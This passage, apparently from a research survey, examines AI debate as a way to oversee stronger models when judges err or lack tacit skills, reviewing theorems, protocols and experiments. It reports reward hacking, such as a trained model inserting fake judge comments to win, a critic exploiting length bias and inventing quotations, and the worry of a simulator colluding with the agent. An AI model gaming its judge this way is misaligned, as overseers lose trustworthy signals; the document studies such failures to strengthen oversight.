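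Feature debate avoids this problem by assuming that the judge knows the function *f*, so the judge knows the answer once the debaters have revealed every relevant feature. Alice could read out the brightness of every pixel on the slide, but a judge without a pathologist's training doesn't know which function of the pixels means "damaged".

Occasional misreadings by the judge can also multiply the debaters' mistakes. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who have to learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts. On some tasks, the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least on the order of *dk* mistakes if the judge gets *k* debates wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels need add only about *k* mistakes in the long run.

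A judge can get around a tacit gap if the outcome later becomes visible to anyone. If animals with damaged tissue fall ill within a month, the judge can use illness as the label instead of reading slides. The judge can then use PAC verification to test a predictor that reads the slides, or use the method of Canetti and colleagues to choose between two such predictors by checking one disputed animal. This resembles judging an expert by their track record.

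A blind test requires even less of the judge, who mixes slides from animals that received the compound with slides from animals that didn't and asks Alice to sort them. If she does much better than chance, and the slides don't differ in some irrelevant way such as their staining, the compound has changed the tissue. The judge can score her answers from the record of which animals received the compound, even if the judge can't see any difference between the slides. But the test doesn't show whether the change is harmful. If the harm would take thirty years to appear, a judge who has to decide this year has no outcomes to check.

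## When the judge answers questions beyond its knowledge

A judge who can't tell whether a slide shows damage can say so, in which case the debate may end without a verdict. If the judge instead answers confidently and wrongly, the debate can end in a false verdict, and a debater who can predict the mistake can make the whole debate depend on it.

### A thousand misjudged numbers

Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are up to a million. There are 78,498. The judge mistakes 1,000 composite numbers, such as 91 (7 × 13), for primes and classifies every other number correctly. These errors affect 0.1% of the million leaf questions, so checking a randomly chosen number has only a one in a thousand chance of finding a mistake.

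Alice honestly claims 78,498. Bob knows that the judge thinks 91 is prime, so he halves the range 20 times, always disputing the half that contains 91. Alice ends up defending the claim that 91 is not prime, and the judge rules against her. Bob can do this in every debate. The only total Alice can defend against him is 79,498, the number of primes this judge would count.

Suppose the judge instead says "I don't know" about those thousand numbers, and a debate that ends with that answer has no verdict. The table shows what happens when both debaters play as well as they can.

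| Judge's answer on the thousand numbers | Alice claims 78,498 (true) | Alice claims 79,498 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not prime" | Accepted | Rejected |
| "I don't know" | No verdict | No verdict |
| "Prime" | Rejected | Accepted |

If the judge admits ignorance, soundness still holds but completeness fails, because Bob can still block the true total. Soundness and completeness both fail if the judge is confidently wrong.

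The harm comes from mistakes that a debater can predict. If the judge answered one question in a thousand wrongly at random, whatever the number, Bob would gain nothing by steering the debate, and about one debate in a thousand would go wrong.

A debater doesn't have to intend any of this. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that training on human approval concentrates an AI's errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them, even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. They are most concerned about tasks without clear criteria for success on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Science often recovers from such flaws because later experiments expose them, as happened with the 19th-century belief that light travels through an invisible ether. But if researchers wrongly judge an AI system to be safe, a developer might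 deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

AI models that stand in for human judges rarely indicate that they don't know an answer. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes a panel of AI judges that could report being unsure. In 1,511 rulings none of them did, and the lowest confidence any of them gave was 0.56. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that large models tend to answer wrongly rather than abstain when they have too little information. Discarding low-confidence verdicts would miss many errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that 41% of GPT-6's errors on one benchmark for AI judges, and 25% on another, came with a confidence of at least 90%.

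### "Good human input"

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, explicitly assumes that the judge is reliable. The sketch is about an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person one to three weeks. Under the heading "good human input", it assumes that human judgements, or a model's simulation of them, "sufficiently reliably reward correct answers, over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries".

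The full argument has four main claims: training has brought the debaters close to their best play, best play gives mostly correct answers, the error rate stays low once the agent is in use, and a few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm. Good human input supports the second claim. Like the plan in the oracle theorems, Buhl and colleagues' argument requires debate to match a process, M, that would take too much computation to run. It also requires M's answers to be mostly true. M works through every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated person judge the end of every branch, so its answers depend on those judgements.

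The assumption has two parts, because the sketch has a model predict the human's verdicts. The human's verdicts must have little systematic error relative to the truth, and the model's predictions must have little systematic error relative to the human's verdicts. Random errors matter less, since they should cancel out during training.

For the first part, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare people's verdicts with known answers. In other fields, they could at least check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether judges show known biases. There are many such biases, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that even trained judges show anchoring and hindsight bias. Buhl and colleagues list three weaknesses in this evidence: good judgement in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, people may have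 undiscovered biases, and nobody knows how much error is acceptable.

For the second part, they mainly worry that the simulating model might deliberately misrepresent people, perhaps in collusion with the agent. They propose testing whether the model is capable of this. An honest simulation could also be poor. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that weaker models respond to debate differently from people.

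Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. They note that some truths may rest on learned intuitions, such as a researcher's sense of which AI project is promising, and that this would limit the questions debate can answer. They worry more about false claims that debaters can defend. For instance, a debater could use one word in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only the leaves might not notice.

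### Judges pushed outside familiar questions

The institute, often called UK AISI, also posted the sketch online, where the computer engineer Wei Dai questioned this assumption in the comments. He worried that debaters would push judges, real or simulated, towards questions unlike any they had met before. A person facing such a question might answer in confusion or need a long time to think it through philosophically. A debater might also find an odd input that works on a person the way a jailbreak works on a chatbot. This could happen during the debaters' training, so keeping the questions after deployment similar to those in training would not be enough.

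Irving broadly agreed. He hoped to assume only that people are usually right about the questions they normally meet, and to find protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from those questions. He conceded that if people needed AI advice mainly on unfamiliar questions, such a protocol would be too limited to compete with less cautious systems. He also suggested using people's judgement on familiar questions to check a formal specification of part of a subject, and then relying on the specification instead.

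Dai replied that philosophers' formal theories have tended to look good at first and then turn out to be flawed. Irving answered with the example of Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works over a wide range. Before physicists had a better theory, they already knew the range in which they had tested Newton's. Irving suggested that debaters might likewise be able to show that a question lies outside a theory's tested range, even if they could not explain the better theory to a judge. Dai thought an AI that relied on Newtonian physics for every question about physics would be a disaster, especially if it had adversaries. Irving accepted that his approach fails if success depends on the better theory.

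His suggestion works fairly well for tacit gaps. Bob may be unable to teach the judge to read a slide, but he can argue that the judge can't read it, and testing the judge on slides with known diagnoses would show whether Bob is right. If he is, the judge would have a reason to say "I don't know".

Another commenter doubted that the assumption was enough even for familiar questions. Even if a reasonable person judged every branch of an enormous tree of arguments, the result might not be true.

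### Letting Bob overrule the judge

In Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the protocol lets Bob correct some of the judge's answers. It rests on one assumption about the human oracle *H*:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[H(x)\text{ is wrong}\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here the distribution μ gives how often each question *x* comes up, and ε is a small number. The judge may be wrong about a few questions, and nobody needs to know which ones. Irving relies on other methods to handle errors in known places.

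Bob may overrule the judge on any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. He has to choose the set before the debate, but it could be far too large to write down, so the protocol uses a copy of Bob instead:

1. Bob sees the main question, and the protocol saves a copy of him, called Cliff.
2. The protocol draws sample questions from μ and asks Cliff which of them he would overrule. It resets him after each one, so his answers can't depend on the earlier samples. It also checks that he does not overrule too many.
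3. Alice and Bob hold their debate.
4. If they reach a question that Cliff would overrule, Bob decides the answer. Otherwise the human decides.

In the prime count, suppose μ weights every number up to a million equally and ε is 0.1%. An honest Bob can overrule the judge on exactly the thousand numbers it gets wrong, so the false total of 79,498 no longer wins. But a dishonest Bob can overrule a thousand correct answers, so Alice can't defend the true total either. She can still defend the claim that there are fewer than 100,000 primes, because the judge's thousand mistakes and Bob's thousand changes could raise the count to at most 80,498. Irving writes that, with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors.

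Realistic debaters may do worse, because Cliff has to work out his position on a huge number of questions in advance. Irving does not know how to let him do this gradually during the debate.

Another difficulty is choosing whether μ describes the questions people normally receive or the questions trained debaters bring to the judge, since the two may be very different. A judge who is wrong on 0.1% of normal questions could be wrong on most of the questions in a debate. Developers can observe which questions debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that the judge is right about nearly all of them.

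In a comment, Dai gave an example where the rule defeats Alice even if the human is replaced with a perfect oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. The main question is whether one particular program stops. Only a tiny fraction of all possible questions bear on it, so Bob can overrule the oracle's answers to all of them. Alice can then win only if she can prove the answer without the oracle.

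Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when most of the questions have no known answers. Irving suggested having larger and more expert teams spend more time on some questions and comparing their answers with the judge's. He also suggested that developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly, but he admitted that this method is based on what is competitive rather than what is safe. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too simple, because people make more mistakes when tired, rushed, unskilled or manipulated, and manipulation pushes the mistakes in a chosen direction.

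### Half the slides wrong

Whether a missing perceptual skill fits Irving's assumption depends on μ. In a made-up example, a judge normally receives a million questions, 500 of them about tissue slides, and gets half of those wrong and everything else right. That is 250 errors, or 0.025%, well within an ε of 0.1%. An honest Bob who can read slides corrects the errors, so Alice can't win by calling damaged tissue healthy.

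The same allowance lets a dishonest Bob overrule all 500 answers about slides. Alice then can't establish any claim that depends on a slide, even if the judge happens to read it correctly. The rule protects the judge from false claims about tissue, but it doesn't give the judge a pathologist's ability to read slides.

Now suppose the debates are about toxic compounds and 60% of their leaf questions concern slides. The judge's error rate across all the leaf questions is then 30%, so the assumption fails. A developer who knows that the judge can't read slides would do better to send the slides to a pathologist.

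### Debaters who have to learn the judge

So far, the debaters have known how the judge will rule. In training they have to learn this from the verdicts, and Lechner and colleagues model how many wrong answers they give while learning. In each round, one debater proposes an answer to a question, both make arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face, and nobody ever tells them the correct answer. As before, *d* is the most mistakes that the best deterministic pair of debaters makes when every verdict is right.

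The proof that a few wrong verdicts can be very harmful uses a single, repeated question. In an instance with *d* = 10, there are 40 possible arguments. Exactly one of them convinces the judge if the true answer is yes, and none does if it is no. Each debate can test two arguments, so 20 debates test them all. A pair that alternates between yes and no during those debates makes 10 mistakes.

Suppose the judge now wrongly says no the first five times the convincing argument comes up. The debaters have to try every argument six times to be sure, which takes 120 debates and, with the same alternating answers, leads to 60 mistakes. No strategy avoids this kind of growth, so *k* wrong verdicts can force on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes.

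Lechner and colleagues also found a strategy that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average for any set of possible judges where *d* is finite. It runs 4*k* copies of the learner, gives each verdict to one randomly chosen copy, and answers by majority vote. The *k* wrong verdicts can reach at most *k* copies, so most copies learn only from correct verdicts.

In another example, the judge's verdict is right for three of the four possible exchanges about each question. Cooperating debaters who pick exchanges at random and go with the majority of past verdicts average fewer than nine mistakes, however long they continue. If a third of the verdicts are also corrupted so that they are always wrong, the chance of a right verdict falls to 2/3 × 3/4, or one half. The verdicts then carry no information, so the debaters do no better than guessing.

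These results assume that the debaters cooperate. Lechner and colleagues give a case in which cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opponents who each guard against their own worst case can be wrong half the time. Cooperation here means that both debaters want the correct answer, which a developer can't assume of a system that needs oversight.

In this model, as with the human oracle, the true judge determines the correct answer, which is the one a debater can defend before that judge against every possible reply. A verdict is wrong if it differs from what the true judge would have said, so a true judge who misreads every damaged slide makes no errors. A developer could instead name a pathologist as the true judge and count the untrained judge's misreadings as errors, but then *k* and the bound on mistakes both grow with every misread slide.

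### Bounds on a person's mistakes

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang and colleagues keep the truth separate from the judge. A claim is true or false whatever the person reviewing it thinks, and the person may carry out a check badly. They use two bounds for each check. A false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most *q*, and the person performs the check correctly with probability at least *c*. In the worst case a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

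$$\bar q=1-c\,(1-q)$$

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check. An evidence score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, however the AI answers.

If a conference schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements, a perfectly performed check of a random requirement misses the problem 99% of the time. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, $\bar q$ is 0.991, and accepting the schedule with δ = 5% takes 332 passed checks. A correct schedule must also pass all 332. If any slip might cause a rejection, its guaranteed chance of acceptance is $0.9^{332}$, less than one in a quadrillion. More checks strengthen soundness but weaken completeness, so when the judge is careless, there may be no number of checks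 that satisfies both.

Better checks can solve this. To test a claimed product of two large matrices, a person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In the paper's example, the person does each test correctly about 99% of the time, and five tests limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%. Multiplying the matrices in full once would be conclusive if done perfectly, but it takes so much concentration that the limit is 6.2%. Zhang and colleagues chose these reliability figures for illustration and did not measure them.

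If a judge mistakes every damaged slide for a healthy one, *c* is 0 and $\bar q$ is 1. Passed checks then add no evidence, and the judge never accepts the claim. The formula has the same effect as letting the judge answer "I don't know", provided someone has set *c* correctly. If the developer believes *c* is 0.9, the score rises with every misread slide until the judge accepts a false claim.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, without the prescribed checks or the evidence score, and have not yet tested people. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 15% of another model's false initial answers and 67% of its true ones. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the false answers and 25% of the true ones, so it was no longer more likely to accept a true answer than a false one.

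They propose an experiment in which three groups of people review the same claims with the same tools and total time. One group would check each claim all at once, another would make small checks using evidence supplied in advance, and the third would make the same small checks but request evidence as needed. The researchers would record every check to tell whether a wrong verdict came from missing evidence or from a person's mistake.

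An average success rate from such a study would not establish *c*, which has to hold after any course of dialogue and against an AI that presents accurate information in a confusing way. A stricter test could plant checks with known answers and reward a team of people or AI systems for making the judge fail them. Even for one fixed way of presenting a check, it would take about 3,000 trials without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the judge errs less than once in a thousand times. The team might also miss a presentation that would fool the judge.

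## What experiments with weaker judges have tested

To test debate with a judge weaker than the debaters, an experimenter has to find or create that weakness. In 2018, AI systems were still worse than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues proposed showing the debaters information that the judge could not see and limiting how much of it they could pass on. They described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

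Many later experiments made the same substitution, which replaces the theorems' computational gap with an evidence gap. One way to sort the experiments is to ask whether the judge could answer alone if given everything the debaters had. If so, the judge lacked only evidence.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Two programs saw the whole image and named different digits, one right and one wrong. They took turns showing the judge one lit pixel at a time until it had six. They could not fake pixels. The judge then chose between the two digits.

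The judge, a small neural network, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six lit pixels picked at random. When the debaters picked the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to work. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

These results depended on making the liar name a digit at the start. If any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels. Even when the liar had to name a digit, some lies worked well, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players could reveal only lit pixels, so an honest player could not rule out an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 has a stroke.

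The judge saw only a small part of each image but could interpret what it saw, because Irving and colleagues had trained it on 30,000 batches of 128 images, each reduced to six random pixels and labeled with the right answer. When the honest player revealed a telling pixel, the judge had already learned what it suggested. An untrained network would be a better model of a gap in tacit knowledge. Its judgments would be unrelated to the digits, so the honest player would have no systematic advantage.

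"AI Safety via Debate" also describes an informal experiment in which people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel to a human judge. The paper reports that it was "extremely difficult to lie" in this game, provided the debaters knew how to play. But the judges could follow the argument because they already knew what cats and dogs look like.

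### Stories the judge has not read

Other researchers hid a text instead of a picture. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full text saw both arguments and chose an answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate. The group then added a round of counter-arguments, and *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports that judges still did about as well without any arguments.

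Longer debates between skilled people worked better. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 6,000 words, counting punctuation marks. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had checked against the text. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

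Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser assigned to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. By the end of a debate, they had seen on average only 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage, partly because GPT-4 quoted little useful evidence and argued poorly for wrong answers.

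In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive one. The table gives the judges' accuracy in both experiments.

| Judges and debaters | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | Not measured | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
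| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | Not measured | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| People judging AI models (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| AI models judging AI models (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Khan and colleagues also found that model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a lone consultant became more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports similar results for trained debaters. The judge answered 65.7% of the harder questions correctly after debates and 56.7% after hearing a single consultant. With two consultants, the figure was 62.0%, so much of the benefit of debate came from hearing both sides.

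The last column of the table shows that the judges had an evidence gap. They already understood fiction, so they could answer almost every question once they had the story. Khan and colleagues describe their judges as lacking the information but "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. Michael and colleagues caution that they tested only a limited kind of expertise gap, and that it is unclear whether their result would carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in skills such as reasoning and persuasion.

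Even with this kind of gap, rhetoric can affect the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story they had not seen and picked the culprit. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for instance by adding padding, logical fallacies or professional-sounding jargon. This moved judgements towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effect of jargon alone, about 7 points, was not statistically significant.

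The experiment probably makes debate look more fragile than it is. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had shifted at least one of six AI judges. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the padding or the fallacy.

### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate would still help when nothing was hidden from the judge. It used nine sets of questions. Three had an article that the judge could not see. Of the other six, five were text questions in subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and one combined text with images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

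On the questions with an article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but giving the judge the article worked better still. On the text questions without an article, the results varied with the judge:

- GPT-3.5 was somewhat more accurate after a debate than when it answered alone.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant gain.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone.
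- Gemini 1.5 Pro also did better alone than when it judged debates between copies of itself.

Debate beat consultancy throughout, though Kenton and colleagues note that consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They suggest that developers had trained the judges mostly to answer questions directly and less to judge debates. The study did not test human judges or train the debaters to win.

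These judges may have lacked a scientific fact, a concept or time to reason. The experiment did not separate these possibilities, so the small average gain doesn't show which gap remained after debate.

The college-level image questions, which seem closest to the problem of the tissue slide, did not test a gap in perception between the judge and the debaters. Both saw the picture, and Gemini 1.5 Pro played every role because it was the only one of the four models that could process images. Debate made no statistically significant difference on these questions.

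*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies differences in general ability, using games between stronger and weaker models to represent oversight. According to a summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, debate did best of the four games at a given difference in skill, but oversight succeeded less often in all four as the overseen model grew stronger. A single skill rating cannot show whether the weaker model lost because it reasoned less deeply or because it failed to recognise something.

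### Critics for code and puzzles

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the debaters argue for what they believed. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic then says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The judge can see the whole problem in both cases.

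The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score, in points |
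|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

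In all three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In a review of debates that ended in a correct verdict, these judges did their own checking in at least 91% of cases. The gpt-oss-20B judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

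Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairs, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. Elasky and colleagues stress that they tested only five pairs, that the size of the gain depended on the prompt, and that they did not use the verdicts to train a model. They hope the method will help with less clear-cut work, such as judging a research proposal, but have not tested this.

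The critics in these tasks could point to something the judge could check. A critic can name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can trace what the program does with that input. A judge who can't work out the rule of a puzzle can still test a stated rule on the example grids. This resembles the easiest type of concept gap, where one sentence supplies the missing idea.

An untrained judge of tissue slides can only take a critic's word for what a slide shows. The unsuccessful judges did the same with criticism they might have been able to check. If the two conditions hold more generally, debate should help little with a tacit gap, however good the critic is.

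### Training a model against a weaker judge

The experiments described so far mostly tested whether debate improves a judge's verdicts. Developers also need to know what happens when they train a model on those verdicts for a long time. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model produces answers, an AI judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking, instead of giving better answers.

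Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train further. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the test problems. The baseline had one role, Alice, who wrote a solution for the judge to score. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised Alice's solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

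In the baseline, the judge's scores kept rising while the solutions got worse. Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, which appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up.

| Source of the training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
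|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

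A second test came close to varying the computational gap alone. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so it had the same knowledge but could reason much less. A single criticism now protected the judge less well. When Alice could also reply to Bob, her accuracy nearly reached the level obtained with the unrestricted judge and a single criticism. The theorems suggest that a reply should help in this way, although the debaters behaved far from ideally, with Bob inventing quotations and errors and Alice responding with accusations and text in capital letters.

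Debate also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such limits could prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

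A debater can recognise a correct solution without being able to persuade the judge of it, even in mathematics. In a separate test, Bob had to say whether Alice's solutions were right, and the researchers used the true answers only to decide his reward. He learned to do this accurately, but improved only slowly when they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the true verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too stubborn or its verdicts too noisy.

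The paper lists several reasons why its results might not carry over to human oversight. The judge and the debaters had similar designs and training, whereas people and AI systems may differ in ways these models did not. The experiments also used mathematics, which has definite answers, and persuasive falsehoods may be harder to detect in subjects without them.

### People and models on unfamiliar science

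*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) compared human and model judges on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules). In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement about the topic and another defended a false one. Judges chose between the statements, read the debate and chose again, so their first choice served as the baseline. The researchers analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI models.

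| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% (not significant) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Accuracy did not improve among people who questioned a single consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is encouraging, but accuracy before the debate was below the 50% expected from guessing. In a variant that asked about a related statement after the debate, people were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. When small groups voted and gave more weight to confident members, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Enlarging panels of AI judges from three to seven made no reliable difference.

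Despite the title, several of the AI judges scored far higher than the people, probably because their training data included the relevant facts and they had less to learn from the debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of disputed factual claims, found that people and ordinary AI judges were both about 70% accurate after debates. AI judges instructed to adopt human personas reached 78.5%.

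The people in the 2026 study lacked domain knowledge, and no one gave them a document that would have settled the question, which makes the study more realistic than the hidden-story experiments. But they mainly lacked facts that a debater could state in a sentence, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever carried passengers. They did not need training or professional experience to recognise the right answer.

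The researchers acknowledge that the questions were simple in structure and that domain experts had not checked the statements. They also assigned each debater a statement to defend. The results therefore describe typical performance, not how a judge would fare against an opponent who searches for the false claim most likely to succeed.

### A judge who has the picture but cannot read it

No published debate experiment seems to have tested a judge who has all the evidence but lacks the perceptual or professional skill to interpret it. In OpenAI's physics debates, the judges did not understand the subject, but the researchers chose puzzles that people could solve by reasoning. The volunteer project *Deception Chess* comes closer to such a test. In its first game, a person played against the chess program Komodo 12 with three advisers, one honest and two trying to mislead. The player could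 see the whole board but needed to rely on the advisers' judgement.

But chess does not isolate that judgement, because an adviser can support a recommendation by listing the moves that would follow. A whole game also combines dozens of decisions into one result. A better test would use single positions that strong players agree on and weaker players find unclear, and would forbid advisers from listing moves.

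A cleaner design would use medical diagnosis. Two radiologists look at a chest X-ray, and the experimenter assigns one to argue that the patient has lung cancer and the other to argue against it. The judge is a layperson who can look at the same X-ray for as long as they like. The experimenter determines the correct answer from what happened later, such as a biopsy result or, for patients who never had a biopsy, several years without a tumour. Using only patients who had biopsies would leave out most of the healthy ones. The experimenter should also choose X-rays that other radiologists usually read correctly, so that the debaters have knowledge to convey.

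Several comparisons would show what the debate contributed:

- **The judge alone with the X-ray.** This measures how much skill the judge already has.
- **The judge with one radiologist.** The radiologist would defend an assigned answer, as in consultancy.
- **The debate without the X-ray.** If judges do equally well without it, they are assessing the speakers and not the image.
- **New X-rays after the debates, with no help.** If judges have improved, the debates taught them something, as the one-page sheet did for the novice chick sexers.

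Judges should not learn the outcomes until the end, or they might work out which radiologist to trust. The experiment would also need about 350 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level.

The most informative cases would be those that radiologists read reliably but a written checklist does not settle. If the checklist settles a case, a debater could win by pointing to an item on it. If lay judges still did much better after debates about cases the checklist does not settle, the radiologists must have either conveyed something it left out or revealed that they were defending a falsehood by sounding less sure.

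The experimenter could tell these explanations apart by replacing the radiologists with AI systems that read X-rays equally well and training them to win the debates. If the judges had been relying on hesitation or tone, their advantage should shrink as the debaters learned to lie more smoothly, but it should last if the debates helped the judges see what was on the X-ray.

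## Supervising knowledge that cannot be broken into checkable claims

If lay judges learned nothing from the radiologists' debates, a developer would need another way to use the radiologists' knowledge. Researchers have proposed several ways to supervise such knowledge without splitting it into smaller claims. Some change how a model learns or what it reports, while others train the judge or rely on how often an expert has been right. Each replaces decomposition with a different assumption.

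### Instructions for recognising a husky

In the debate about a scan, two learning methods could fit every biopsy and still disagree about a new patient. For such cases, Paul Christiano proposed learning the prior, which chooses between the methods using people's judgments of what is plausible. Barnes explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

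The labellers in her example know what dogs look like but can't tell all the breeds apart. They have one collection of correctly labelled photos, in which every husky stands on snow. They need to label a second collection, in which some huskies stand on grass. A neural network trained on the first collection might learn that white pixels in the lower half of a photo mean "husky". That rule fits the labelled photos perfectly, but people find it much less plausible than one that describes the dog.

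Imitative generalisation uses this reaction. It searches for a text *z*, here a set of labelling instructions, that makes the following sum as large as possible:

$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\log P_H(z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y\mid x,z)\Big]$$

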